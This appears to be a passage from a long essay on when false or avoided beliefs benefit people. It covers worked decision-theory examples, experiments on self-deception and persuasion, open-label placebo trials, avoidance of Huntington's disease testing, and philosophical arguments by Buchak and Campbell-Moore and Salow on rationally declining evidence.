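Suppose the climber can also wait for rescue, which is worth 0 to him. Landing safely is worth 10, and falling is worth −*C*. The calibrated climber values the leap at 7.5 − 0.25*C*, so he jumps only if *C* is below 30. The certain climber sees no risk and always jumps. His actual chance of landing safely is 0.9, so he gets 9 − 0.1*C* on average, which is better than waiting only if *C* is below 90.

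| Cost of a fall | Calibrated climber | Certain climber |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Jumps: +2.5 | Jumps: +7 |
| 50 | Waits: 0 | Jumps: +4 |
| 200 | Waits: 0 | Jumps: −11 |

In James's own story the climber can't wait for rescue, so certainty is better for him whatever a fall costs.

A little overconfidence can be worse than none. Suppose a successful leap is worth 10 to a climber and a fall is worth −50. If his credence in success is 0.85, he values the leap at 8.5 − 7.5 = +1 and jumps. But his real chance is 0.81, so he loses 1.4 on average. More confidence would have raised his chance enough to make the leap worthwhile.

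The certain climber would also lose his advantage if he learnt the formula and kept applying it. Each time he lowered his credence to match his chance, the chance would fall again, from 0.9 to 0.84, then to 0.804, and so on towards 0.75. If a fall means a loss of 50, he would end up waiting for rescue, and free, true information would have left him 4 worse off. The value of information theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes beliefs matter only through the choices they lead to.

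The certain climber is overconfident, but his belief is closer to the truth on average than the calibrated climber's. A common way to score a credence is to count success as 1 and failure as 0, then square the difference between the credence and the result. The certain climber is exactly right nine times in ten and completely wrong once, so his average squared error is 0.1. The calibrated climber is off by 0.25 three times in four and by 0.75 otherwise, so his is about 0.19. The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised cases of this kind in 2013 as a problem for explaining rational belief as the pursuit of accuracy. A climber who cared only about accuracy would want to be certain, even though the evidence would never support certainty.

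### When any belief would come true

In Greaves's version of the leap, the chance of success equals the jumper's credence that he will succeed. If he is certain that he will get across, he will, and if his credence is 0.2, he has a 20% chance. Every credence is calibrated, so the confident jumper's self-fulfilling belief is true as well as useful.

His evidence doesn't tell him which credence to adopt. If he is certain that he will succeed, everything he knows supports that belief, and the same is true if he is certain that he will fall. Aiming for accuracy narrows the choice only slightly. With a credence of *x*, his average squared error is *x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.25 when *x* is one half and zero when *x* is 0 or 1, so certainty of success and certainty of failure are equally accurate.

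The jumper would naturally choose to be certain that he will succeed, because he wants to live. He could choose this belief for its benefits without believing anything against his evidence. He has no evidence of success before he forms an opinion, so certainty would be arbitrary, but so would every other credence, including one half.

### Confidence and effort

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) summarizes two other economic models in which confidence helps people. In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2002 model, confidence motivates people to overcome self-control problems, while in Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite's 2004 model, it improves performance directly.

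Overconfidence can help a student with present bias. Suppose she counts delayed payoffs at half their value. The effort of studying for an exam is worth −6 to her now, and passing is worth 16 later. She has a 60% chance of passing if she studies and none if she doesn't. Without discounting, studying is worth 9.6 − 6 = +3.6. But when the time comes, it feels like 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, so she watches television. If she wrongly thought her chance was 80%, studying would feel like 6.4 − 6 = +0.4, so she would study and be 3.6 better off on average.

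Her mistake about her ability cancels out her present bias. If her real chance were 30%, the mistake would hurt her, because she would still study even though studying would be worth 4.8 − 6 = −1.2 before any discounting.

A student like this may have reason to avoid information even if her beliefs are accurate. Suppose her chance of passing is equally likely to be 60% or 100%, and she could find out which by taking a free practice test. Without the test, her credence is 0.8 and she studies. If she takes the test and learns her chance is 60%, she gives up and loses the 3.6 that studying was worth. If she learns it is 100%, she studies as she would have anyway. On average, taking the test therefore leaves her worse off by 1.8. A commitment device that made her study would also solve the problem, and she could then take the test safely.

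Compte and Postlewaite's model is closer to the climber's situation. Suppose a saleswoman's chance of success at each pitch follows the climber's formula, and she judges that chance by the pitches she remembers. If she remembers them all, her credence settles at 0.75 and she succeeds 75% of the time. If she dismisses half of her failures as bad luck and forgets them, her credence settles at about 0.92 and she succeeds about 85% of the time. She then overestimates her chance of success, but makes about ten more sales per hundred pitches than if she remembered every failure.

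She also takes on some pitches that she should refuse. If a sale is worth 10 to her, she will pitch whenever a failure would cost her less than about 115, but she should pitch only if it would cost her less than about 58. Overconfidence is therefore better suited to people who lose little when they fail.

### A seller who cannot keep a secret

The student and the saleswoman would benefit from their confidence even if nobody else knew about it. In the LessWrong post *Epistemic vs Instrumental Rationality*, Wei Dai (2009) describes a false belief that helps because other people can find out about it. A homeowner who has to leave town hires an agent to sell her house. He is honest and hard-working but can't keep a secret. If she tells him the lowest price she would accept, buyers will find out and offer little more, so she has a good reason to give him a higher figure. Dai then asks what she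 should do if the agent is her own future self.

Some readers objected that a minimum price is a decision, so raising it isn't a lie. Dai therefore added that the bank will repossess the house if it hasn't sold by a certain date. The owner is then better off selling for any amount above what she owes on the mortgage, and believing that she owes more than she does would help her.

Suppose the seller owes £200,000, and the most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be anything from £200,000 to £260,000. The buyer can tell how much she thinks she owes and offers a pound more. If she knows the true amount, she always sells but has only a pound left after repaying the debt. If she thinks she owes £230,000, half of buyers will pay that much and she has £30,000 left from each sale, for an average of £15,000. If she thinks she owes £250,000, only one buyer in six will pay, and her average falls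 to about £8,300.

Several readers said the best solution is to fix the leak. Another suggested a binding contract with a third party, like the buyer's bet in Schelling's house example. Either would get her the higher price without a false belief. One reader doubted that a rational person could keep the belief, since she would suspect she had inflated the figure and adjust it back down.

Another reply was that if everyone did this, the advantages would cancel out but the false beliefs would still do harm. If buyers convinced themselves they could afford less than they really could, some sales that would have benefited both sides would fall through, as in a race to make commitments.

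### Fooling oneself to fool others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. A liar has to hide what she knows, and may give herself away by fidgeting or forcing a smile. Someone who believes her own exaggerations has nothing to hide, and may also avoid the guilt of lying.

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this with 288 people in Munich, who took an intelligence test in groups of four. Before anyone learnt their result, the researchers told half of them that they could each earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had come in the top two of their group. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they were in the top two. The correct average was 50%, since half of each group is in the top two. The average estimate was 62.0% among people who knew about the interviews and 57.8% among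 the others.

A difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in twenty. A second experiment with 400 people gave much stronger evidence, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4%. The researchers paid people for accurate answers, but the payment was a weak deterrent to overconfidence, because with a prize of €3, someone whose credence was 12 percentage points too high lost only about two cents on average.

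To find out whether confidence helped in the interviews, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave everyone a hint about their result in the form of a coloured ball. The hint was right three times in four, so among people who had done equally well, some got good news and others bad news by luck. In the interview, each contestant could say only one sentence, stating how likely they thought they were to have come in the top two. On a scale from 0 to 100, interviewers rated contestants who had received good news 5.7 points higher than equally successful contestants who had received bad news. About half the benefit of confidence came from claiming a higher likelihood, and the rest apparently came from the way people said it.

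The researchers estimated that each extra point of confidence raised the rating by about 0.32 points. Knowing about the interviews raised people's confidence by 4.2 points, so that increase would have raised the rating by only about 1.3 points.

The experiments also don't directly show that people who deceived themselves did better as a result. In the second experiment, contestants who knew about the interviews before stating their beliefs did no better than contestants who found out afterwards. By the end of the interviews, both groups were about equally confident, perhaps because the second group had convinced themselves they were good as soon as they heard about the interviews. In some sessions of the first experiment, interviewers had a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, and confidence did not seem to impress them. But only two of the 48 contestants in those sessions had received good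 news without deserving it, so this result is unreliable.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found the same pattern in an experiment with written persuasion. Participants who expected to have to convince others of their success overestimated it more than other participants did. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways that made flattering news more likely, and their added confidence made them more persuasive.

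The effect also occurs among people who debate as a hobby. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organizers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Before they knew their side, the two groups had the same beliefs about relevant facts. After preparing, debaters for the motion gave 7.2 percentage points more credence than their opponents to factual claims that favoured it. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms. The assigned side had no clear effect on donations to relevant charities.

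These gaps are about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the Munich experiments and 0.11 in the one by Soldà and colleagues. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't remove them, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 didn't reliably reduce them. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but just as biased about which side would win.

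Debaters whose beliefs suited the side they had to argue got higher scores from the judges, so this bias may help them. But Schwardmann and colleagues found that the bias came partly from people spending their preparation on arguments for their own side. A debater who thinks of five good arguments for a motion and one against will tend to find it convincing unless she remembers that she hardly looked for arguments against it. Her false belief may then be a side effect of preparing well rather than something that helps her win.

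### How overconfidence could spread

Trivers's theory is about how self-deception evolved, which a laboratory experiment can't show. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) built a mathematical model of how overconfidence could spread even if nobody could detect it in others. Two individuals come across something worth *r*. Each claims it if she thinks she is stronger. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one gets *r*. Everyone makes random errors about other people's strength, and overconfident individuals also overestimate their own.

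Suppose an individual without this bias thinks that she and her rival are exactly equal, so she makes no claim. If she is a very poor judge of strength, there is about an even chance that the rival will claim, and an even chance that she would win a fight. Claiming would then be worth

½*r* + ½(½*r* − *c*) = ¾*r* − ½*c*,

which is more than zero if *r* is greater than two-thirds of *c*. Above that point, someone slightly overconfident does better, because she claims in this situation and often finds that nobody opposes her.

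This rough calculation comes close to the results of Johnson and Fowler's simulations. When the errors varied in size, everyone became overconfident if *r* was more than about 0.7 times *c*, and underconfident if it was less. A population with no bias was stable only at the exact point of balance. When all errors were the same size, overconfidence took over completely only if *r* was more than 1.5 times *c*. Greater uncertainty about rivals favoured a larger bias in either direction.

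The advantage depends on the rule that individuals in the model follow. They claim whenever they think they are stronger, without considering what a claim is worth. Someone who knew her own strength and maximised expected utility would also claim against an equal rival when the prize was large enough. Overconfidence makes up for this crude rule, and Johnson and Fowler describe it as a short-cut that gives the same results as a harder calculation. This short-cut may have been easier for natural selection to produce.

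Success in the model also means leaving more descendants or imitators, which is different from well-being. More valuable prizes lead to more fighting, and people may have inherited a level of confidence that suited conflicts less destructive than modern wars. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) models overconfidence together with bluffing, or deceiving others without deceiving oneself. It describes bluffing as a clear but risky advantage and warns that overconfidence can harm the person who has it.

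### Pills that patients know are inert

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill. Patients who think it is medicine often feel better, so the false belief seems useful. Researchers have tested whether the false belief is necessary by giving patients placebos and telling them so.

In *Placebos without Deception*, Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome to three weeks of placebo pills or no treatment. The bottle was labelled "placebo pills", and the doctor or nurse explained that the pills contained no medicine. The doctor or nurse also told patients that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond automatically, as Pavlov's dogs did to a bell, that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary, and that taking the pills faithfully was essential. Both groups heard this explanation before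 learning which group they were in, and had similar amounts of contact with staff.

At the end, 59% of the patients who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others. Most seem to have understood what they were taking. When the researchers asked what was in the pills, 22 of the 29 who answered named a substance such as sugar or flour, or said there was nothing in them. Only one suggested they might contain medicine.

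A larger trial, *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome* (2021), compared open placebos with placebos given in the usual way, so that neither patients nor staff knew who was getting what. It included 262 adults and lasted six weeks. On a 500-point severity scale, symptoms improved by an average of 90.6 points with open placebos, 100.3 with concealed ones and 52.3 with no pills. The difference between the two kinds of placebo could easily be due to chance. If we take the averages at face value, open placebos gave about 80% of the benefit over no pills that concealed ones did. But patients in such trials normally know they might be getting a placebo, so the comparison doesn't show what a firm false belief would have done.

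Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, pooled 60 randomized trials of open placebos with 4,648 participants. The effects below are in standard deviations:

| | Average effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| What people reported | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective measures | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
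| Patients | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Healthy people | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| With an encouraging explanation | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Without one | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.46 |

People who took open placebos reported feeling better, but measurements of their bodies and behaviour showed no clear change. There may still have been one, since 61 of the 66 objective measures came from studies of healthy people, who may have had little room to improve. Deceptive placebos also have a smaller effect on observers' ratings (0.13) than on patients' own (0.26), but both effects are statistically significant.

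Estimates of the effect on patients have fallen as more trials have appeared, from 0.88 and 0.72 in two earlier reviews. Fendel and colleagues suspect that researchers published the most favourable results first. It is also uncertain whether the benefits last. In *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, patients who had an open placebo injection reported about 0.6 points less pain at the end of treatment, on a scale from 0 to 10, than patients who did not, but the difference was not significant over the whole year of follow-up.

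### Why these trials cannot be blinded

In a drug trial, researchers can give the comparison group an identical-looking pill so that both groups have the same hopes and disappointments. In a trial of open placebos, everyone knows whether they are getting one. People who take the pills after an encouraging talk may report an improvement out of politeness, and people who get nothing may feel let down. In the trial by Kaptchuk and colleagues, nine of the 38 untreated patients who answered a question about this said they were at least a little disappointed.

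This is hard to correct for, because expecting to feel better may be how the treatment works. Under the usual rules, this problem alone would have put nearly every trial at high risk of bias. Fendel and colleagues relaxed the rule and still rated only two of the 60 trials as low-risk. In seven trials, the comparison group received the same inert treatment with a neutral explanation, such as a technical reason for using it, and open placebos still did better by 0.50. This comparison controls for the ritual of taking something, but people who have heard an encouraging explanation may still give more favourable answers.

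Patients' behavior can be better evidence than their symptom ratings. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using open label placebo to treat gut disorders* describes a trial in which children and teenagers with abdominal pain could take a real drug, hyoscyamine, whenever they needed it. They took an average of 2.0 pills while on an open placebo and 3.8 without it. But the trial wasn't blind, and a child who knew that the placebo was supposed to help might have waited longer before asking for the drug.

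Nobody knows exactly what produces the relief, if it is real. *Placebos as a Source of Agency* lists conditioning, expectations and social support among the proposed explanations. If conditioning is responsible, the body reacts to taking a pill because pills have helped before, and the patient's beliefs may hardly matter. If expectations are, the patient needs to believe that she will feel better, but not that the pill contains a drug. Her expectation may come true because she holds it, like the confident jumper's in Greaves's example.

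Even an open placebo may rely on some exaggeration. Kaptchuk and colleagues told patients that rigorous tests had shown placebo pills to produce "significant mind-body self-healing processes". Yet to the researchers' knowledge, theirs was the first randomized trial to compare open placebos with no treatment. Patients who believed the explanation could have become more confident than the evidence justified, even though they knew the pills were placebos.

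Less pain is a real gain for someone with irritable bowel syndrome, even if nothing measurable has changed in her gut. But if she concludes that her illness is going away, she may be wrong, and the mistake could lead her to put off treatment she needs.

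## Declining a test for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease whose symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50. They include involuntary movements, trouble with thinking, and psychiatric problems. People need more and more care, and die about 20 years after the symptoms start. Regulators haven't yet approved a treatment that slows the disease, so someone who avoids the test isn't putting off such a treatment. This makes it easier to see why some people at risk would rather not know. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that American regulators aim to decide by 1 May 2027 whether to approve a gene therapy designed to slow the disease.

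A fault in a single gene causes the disease, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A blood test has been available since 1993. An earlier method was 95% to 99% accurate, but the modern test is certain, according to *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (2018). People with a clearly abnormal result will develop the disease if they live long enough, and people with a normal result never will. The test does not show when the symptoms will start or how fast they will progress.

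A test result is relevant to deciding whether to have children, how much to save and when to retire. The laboratory work costs only $200 to $300, so the value of information theorem seems to imply that nearly everyone at risk should take the test.

### Who takes it

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used a study that followed 1,001 at-risk Americans and Canadians for up to ten years. None had taken the test when they joined. About 7% took it during the study, and only about 5% did so before they had any signs of the disease. Rates elsewhere are higher but still low. *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 primer for British doctors, reports that under 20% of people at risk ask for the test before they have symptoms.

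At each visit, a clinician examined the participants for signs of the disease without knowing whether they carried the gene. Participants separately estimated their own chance of carrying it. Those with few signs estimated it at about 40% on average. Among those the clinician was at least 99% sure had the disease, the average estimate was only 52%, and 11% said there was no chance that they carried the gene.

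Oster and colleagues call people's beliefs overly optimistic, but that seems true mainly of people with symptoms. The chance of carrying the gene falls as people grow older without developing signs. By the paper's figures, it is about 37% for someone in her early forties, the average age in the study, so an estimate of 40% is close to the truth for her.

People who were unsure whether they carried the gene also seemed to plan as if they were healthy. Those who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire in a given year as those who knew they didn't, and they more often divorced or made major changes to their finances. People who were unsure behaved almost exactly like those who knew they didn't carry it. This was largely true even of people whose symptoms put their risk above 90%, although they retired somewhat more often.

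For people without symptoms, planning for a healthy life may be quite reasonable. Suppose it is as bad to plan for health and fall ill as to plan for illness and stay healthy. Then someone who thinks her risk is 40% should plan for health, just like someone who thinks it is zero. This doesn't explain why people with clear symptoms carry on as before.

Psychologists call it deliberate ignorance when people choose not to learn something they could easily find out. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 92 studies, Konstantin Offer and colleagues found that nearly a third of people avoided medical information or said they probably would, rising to around 40% for Huntington's disease. The Huntington's figure is well below the share of people who go untested, perhaps because more people say they would take a test than actually do.

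Some people also seem to avoid information because ignorance gives them an excuse to be selfish. In the experiments covered by a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, people could find out for free how their choice would affect someone else, and about 40% chose not to. People behaved generously about 16 percentage points less often when they could stay ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

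### People who learnt their result

Declining the test would be easy to understand if bad news made people miserable for years. Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in a Canadian testing programme for a year. The test results raised the estimated risk for 37 people, lowered it for 58 and left it unchanged for 40.

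People who got good news were less distressed at every follow-up than before the test. Those who learnt that they would probably develop the disease showed no significant change at any follow-up, though their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. After a year, the people whose risk stayed the same were more depressed and had lower well-being than both of the other groups.

This suggests that uncertainty can be harder to live with than bad news, but the people in the programme had asked for an answer. Those who didn't get one may have been disappointed, unlike people who never wanted to know. Everyone also had counselling before and after the test, and people who expected to cope badly had probably stayed away. With only 37 people in the group that got bad news, the study could also have missed a moderate increase in distress.

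Later research has found more signs of strain. Mariano Juárez (2025), in *Living with Risk, Aging with Uncertainty*, reviewed 22 publications on how people live with knowing their risk. A positive result could lead people to grieve in advance for the life they expected to lose and to watch their bodies constantly for symptoms. Others came to accept the result, or looked for information and support. These accounts don't show how common each reaction is.

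Comparing carriers with non-carriers after they have their results can exaggerate the harm done by the news. *Significant Association Between Huntingtin Gene Mutation and Prevalence of Hopelessness* (2021) reports that even before getting their results, people who turned out to carry the gene felt more hopeless than those who didn't. Not knowing can also be harmful. According to *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease* (2026), people at risk often suffer from depression and anxiety because they don't know whether they carry the gene.

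The evidence doesn't show that people who decline the test are generally better off. Many would probably cope with a bad result better than they fear, but no one has tested this by randomly assigning unwilling people to learn their results, because doing so would be unethical.

### When beliefs feel good or bad

The theorem assumes that beliefs matter only through the choices they lead to, and this is the assumption that most clearly fails here. A woman enjoys looking forward to being 60 if she thinks she will be healthy then, and dreads it if she expects to be ill. Economists call the value of these feelings anticipatory utility.

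Such feelings don't automatically make ignorance better. Suppose a woman with a 50% chance of carrying the gene would have 10 units of peace of mind if she knew she didn't carry it and none if she knew she did. If her peace of mind is proportional to her credence that she doesn't carry it, she has 5 units now. After the test she will have either 10 or 0, which also averages 5. Since the test doesn't lower her peace of mind on average and helps her plan, she should take it.

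But she may be able to put a 50% risk out of her mind. If she has 9 units of peace of mind now, the test would lower that by 4 on average, and she should decline it unless being able to plan better is worth more than 4 units to her. She has no false beliefs. In 2003, the economist Botond Koszegi modelled patients who dislike information in this way.

Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed a different model in 2005, in which people gain by being more hopeful than their evidence justifies. They enjoy the hope now, but acting on it leads to worse decisions that hurt them later. The best belief balances the enjoyment against the harm. People needn't choose this belief consciously, since they could reach it by ignoring unwelcome signs.

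Oster and colleagues apply this model to Huntington's disease. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a woman if she has planned for it, and a life with the disease is worth 0 if she has planned for that. Planning for the wrong one costs her 6. Her feelings beforehand are worth 0.8 times whatever she expects her life to be worth. At even risk, she has these prospects:

| | Feelings beforehand | Life itself, on average | Total |
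|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the test | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| No test, believes her risk is 50% | 1.6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| No test, certain she is healthy | 8 | 2 | 10 |

False certainty is best for her, and she would lose it by taking the test. If her feelings counted only 0.4 times as much as she expects, the totals would be 7 with the test and 6 with false certainty, so she would take the test as long as its time and trouble lowered its total by less than 1.

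The advantage of testing grows with her risk, because planning for health becomes more likely to be a mistake. With feelings at 0.4 and a risk of 70%, the test is worth 1.4 more to her than false certainty. If the trouble of testing takes away 1.2, she will decline the test at a risk of 50% and take it once symptoms have raised her risk to 70%.

### How well hope explains the data

Some of the evidence fits this model well. People were more likely to take the test when a clinician had seen clear signs of the disease, or when their signs had recently got worse. Expense and time seem to have mattered little. Only 20% of participants said the expense was an important reason for not having taken the test, and 8% said the same of the time it took, whereas 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

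Some people take the test after symptoms have convinced them that they have the disease, for example to support a disability claim. In another dataset that Oster and colleagues cite, 75% of people who noticed symptoms before being tested went on to have the test. People who are already convinced learn much less from the result, but they also have no hope left to lose.

People's reported beliefs fit the model badly. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the model predicts that a person will be certain she is healthy until her risk passes some threshold above 50%, and will then put her risk at 50%. But untested people put their risk at 42.7% on average, and few claimed to be certain they were healthy. The low estimates of people with obvious symptoms are closer to what the model predicts, but they may have another cause.

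In *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out that the disease can damage the parts of the brain that people use to notice their own impairments. Patients in the studies they review overestimated their own abilities but judged other people's accurately. In one study of known carriers, half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first. Under the model, the share of people who say they have no risk should never increase as the real risk rises, but Klinowski and Paulsen found that it was highest among those with the most visible symptoms.

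Brain damage can't explain why people without the gene decline the test, or why carriers decline it many years before they fall ill. The carriers who missed their own symptoms knew they had the gene, so they were wrong about how ill they were, not about the test result. But if the disease causes much of the optimism among people with symptoms, there is less reason to think that untested people in general deceive themselves. Oster and colleagues reject Koszegi's model partly because it doesn't produce optimistic beliefs. Yet it may better explain the choices of people without symptoms, who have a roughly accurate idea of their risk and prefer not to find out whether they have the gene.

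In either model, someone who declines the test may be choosing the best means to her ends. In Koszegi's model she can do this while believing exactly what her evidence supports, whereas in Brunnermeier and Parker's she does better by believing something it doesn't support. False hope may not make people better off outside that model, since in the British survey of financial forecasts the most optimistic people were less satisfied than realists.

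### Knowledge that weakens self-control

Information can also hurt people by changing what they do later, as the practice test would have hurt the student who struggled to study. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that someone with present bias may have reason to stay ignorant, and they called this strategic ignorance.

Suppose a man knows that he will count delayed harm at half its value. Smoking at a party next week will give him 5 units of pleasure, and the later harm to his health is equally likely to be 8 or 20. If he doesn't read the research to find out which, he will expect a harm of 14 and count it as 7 at the party, so he won't smoke. If he learns that the harm is 20, he won't smoke either. But if he learns that it is only 8, he will count it as 4 and smoke, although this leaves him 3 units worse off overall. Finding out therefore leaves him 1.5 units worse off on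 average, so he is better off not reading the research until he can trust himself to act on it.

His ignorance works like a commitment device, because it stops his later self from using accurate information for ends that he doesn't share now.

### Knowledge that reaches other people

In Britain, insurers may ask for the result of a predictive Huntington's test if a customer wants more than £500,000 of cover. A person who has never taken the test has no result to disclose. In the United States, many people pay for the test themselves to keep the result private.

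Disclosing test results to insurers can hurt people even before they know their own result. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of being a carrier and would need £100,000 of care if they fell ill. Before anyone takes the test, an insurer could cover each of them for £50,000, leaving aside its running costs. If everyone takes the test and the insurer sees the results, carriers will have to pay £100,000 for cover and the others will need none. The average cost is still £50,000, but people can no longer insure against being a carrier. Those who dislike risk would have preferred the test not to exist.

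Fear of insurers doesn't seem to be the main reason for declining. Canadians in the study had less to fear because of their national health system, but only about 7% of them took the test before showing signs, compared with 5% of Americans.

A result can also reveal a relative's status. If a man's grandmother had the disease and he tests positive, his parent on that side must carry the gene too, and that parent may have chosen not to find out.

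### A lottery ticket better left unread

So far, information has made people worse off because of how they feel, how they will behave or how others will react. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that it can be rational to avoid free evidence even without any of these effects. Her theory of choice lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, which expected utility theory doesn't allow.

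Her rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. For an ordinary expected utility maximiser, the weight is the chance itself. A cautious person might use the square of the chance, so a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, illustrate this with a lottery of 100 tickets. A woman holds one ticket but doesn't know its number, and she can choose between two ways of being paid:

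| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Gamble | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose each dollar is worth the same to her. The gamble has an expected value of $1,090, but by her cautious rule it is worth

0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 980.1 + 10 = 990.1.

She therefore prefers the safe $1,000. Now suppose she can find out for free whether her ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000, so her choice doesn't matter. If it is, gambling gives her a 10 in 11 chance of winning $2,000. She values that at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, so she will take the gamble.

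She knows in advance that looking will lead to the same payments as choosing the gamble now, whatever her ticket is. She values those payments at $990.10, so she would rather not look, and she would pay up to $9.90 to stop someone from telling her what her ticket is.

People who maximise expected utility may take this as proof that the rule is irrational, but many people share the preferences that Buchak's theory is meant to allow. Suppose tickets 12 to 100 paid nothing under either option. The safe option would no longer guarantee a prize, and the woman would value it at 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1 and the gamble at 0.10² × 2,000 = 20, so she would gamble. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais drew attention to this pattern of preferring the safe option in the first case and the gamble in the second. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the change lowers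 the expected utility of both options by the same amount. Yet it seems reasonable to give up some expected utility for certainty only when certainty is available.

The harm from looking in the lottery also depends on how she will choose afterward. Looking would do her no harm if she were resolute in McClennen's sense, because she could learn that her ticket was one of the first 11 and still take the safe $1,000 as planned.

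A similar problem, which Pettigrew also discusses, arises for people who can't assign a single probability to an event. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a woman can win 3 if it is heads or lose 2 if it is tails. The bet is worth 0.5 on average, so she accepts. There is also a card in an envelope, either red or black, and she has no idea how likely each colour is. Someone offers to tell her whether the coin and card "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the coin is heads exactly when the card is red, and if they don't, it is heads exactly when the card is black. Either way, her chance of winning could now be anything from 0 to 1. If she judges bets by the worst probability she can't rule out, she will then refuse the bet. By her present standards, the free information would leave her 0.5 worse off on average.

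### Cautious about the truth

Buchak concludes that practical and epistemic goals can conflict because of the nature of rational action. The woman with the lottery ticket has a good practical reason not to look, but she may still be epistemically required to look, because that would improve her beliefs. This would preserve the common view that there is something wrong with avoiding evidence.

Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that a cautious person can also have epistemic reasons to avoid evidence. They assume that an act such as gathering evidence is epistemically rational if it is a good way to get accurate credences. Someone who is rationally cautious in pursuing money should then be equally cautious in pursuing accuracy. Gathering evidence is a risk for her because even good evidence sometimes moves a person away from the truth.

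In Campbell-Moore and Salow's example, a woman's credence in some claim is 0.65, and a piece of evidence will either raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6, with equal probability. To compare her options, they measure error by taking the squared difference between her credence and the truth and dividing it by her credence in whichever answer she thinks more likely. On this measure, she always regards her own credence as the best one to have. If she applied her cautious rule to the squared difference alone, she would think a credence of 0.5 was better than her own 0.65.

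| Her credence | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (no new evidence) | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 (evidence for the claim) | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 (evidence against it) | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Her cautious rule gives a weighted error of 0.455 if she avoids the evidence and 0.470 if she gathers it, so she should avoid it even if she cares only about the truth. A risk-neutral person who used ordinary squared error would gather it, because doing so would lower her average error from 0.2275 to 0.225.

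Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that every cautious person of this kind will face some such case. They leave open whether this shows that avoiding evidence can be epistemically fine or that this sort of caution is irrational. A defender of Buchak could instead reject their assumption that people should be as cautious about accuracy as about money, since it seems odd to decline evidence in order to have more accurate beliefs. But the defender would then have to explain why caution is reasonable in pursuing other goals but not in pursuing the truth.

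None of this gives a cautious person a reason to decline the Huntington's test. The danger in these examples is misleading evidence, which a test that is always right can't give. Whichever result she gets, she will be certain of the truth and can choose the better plan for it. If she declines, it must be for one of the other reasons, such as wanting to keep her peace of mind.

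## A husband and the evidence of an affair: is usefulness a reason to believe?

A woman who declines the Huntington's test can keep her peace of mind without believing anything against her evidence. That is harder for someone who already has the bad news. In *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hannon and Woodard adapt an example from the philosopher John Heil. Alexei values nothing more than his marriage to Anna, but he comes across very good evidence that she is having an affair. He knows that unless he believes she is faithful, he will treat her coldly and they will divorce, which would destroy him. So he convinces himself that she is faithful.

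Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that Anna is having an affair, and a divorce is worth −100 to Alexei. If he accepts the evidence, the divorce is certain. If he convinces himself that she is faithful, there is still a 40% chance that she will leave, and the divorce would then be worth −120 to him because he would be unprepared. His average outcome in that case is −48, so he is 52 better off with a belief that is probably false.

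Those 52 units are a practical reason for the belief. An epistemic reason would have to be evidence about whether Anna is having an affair, such as a hotel receipt in her coat pocket.

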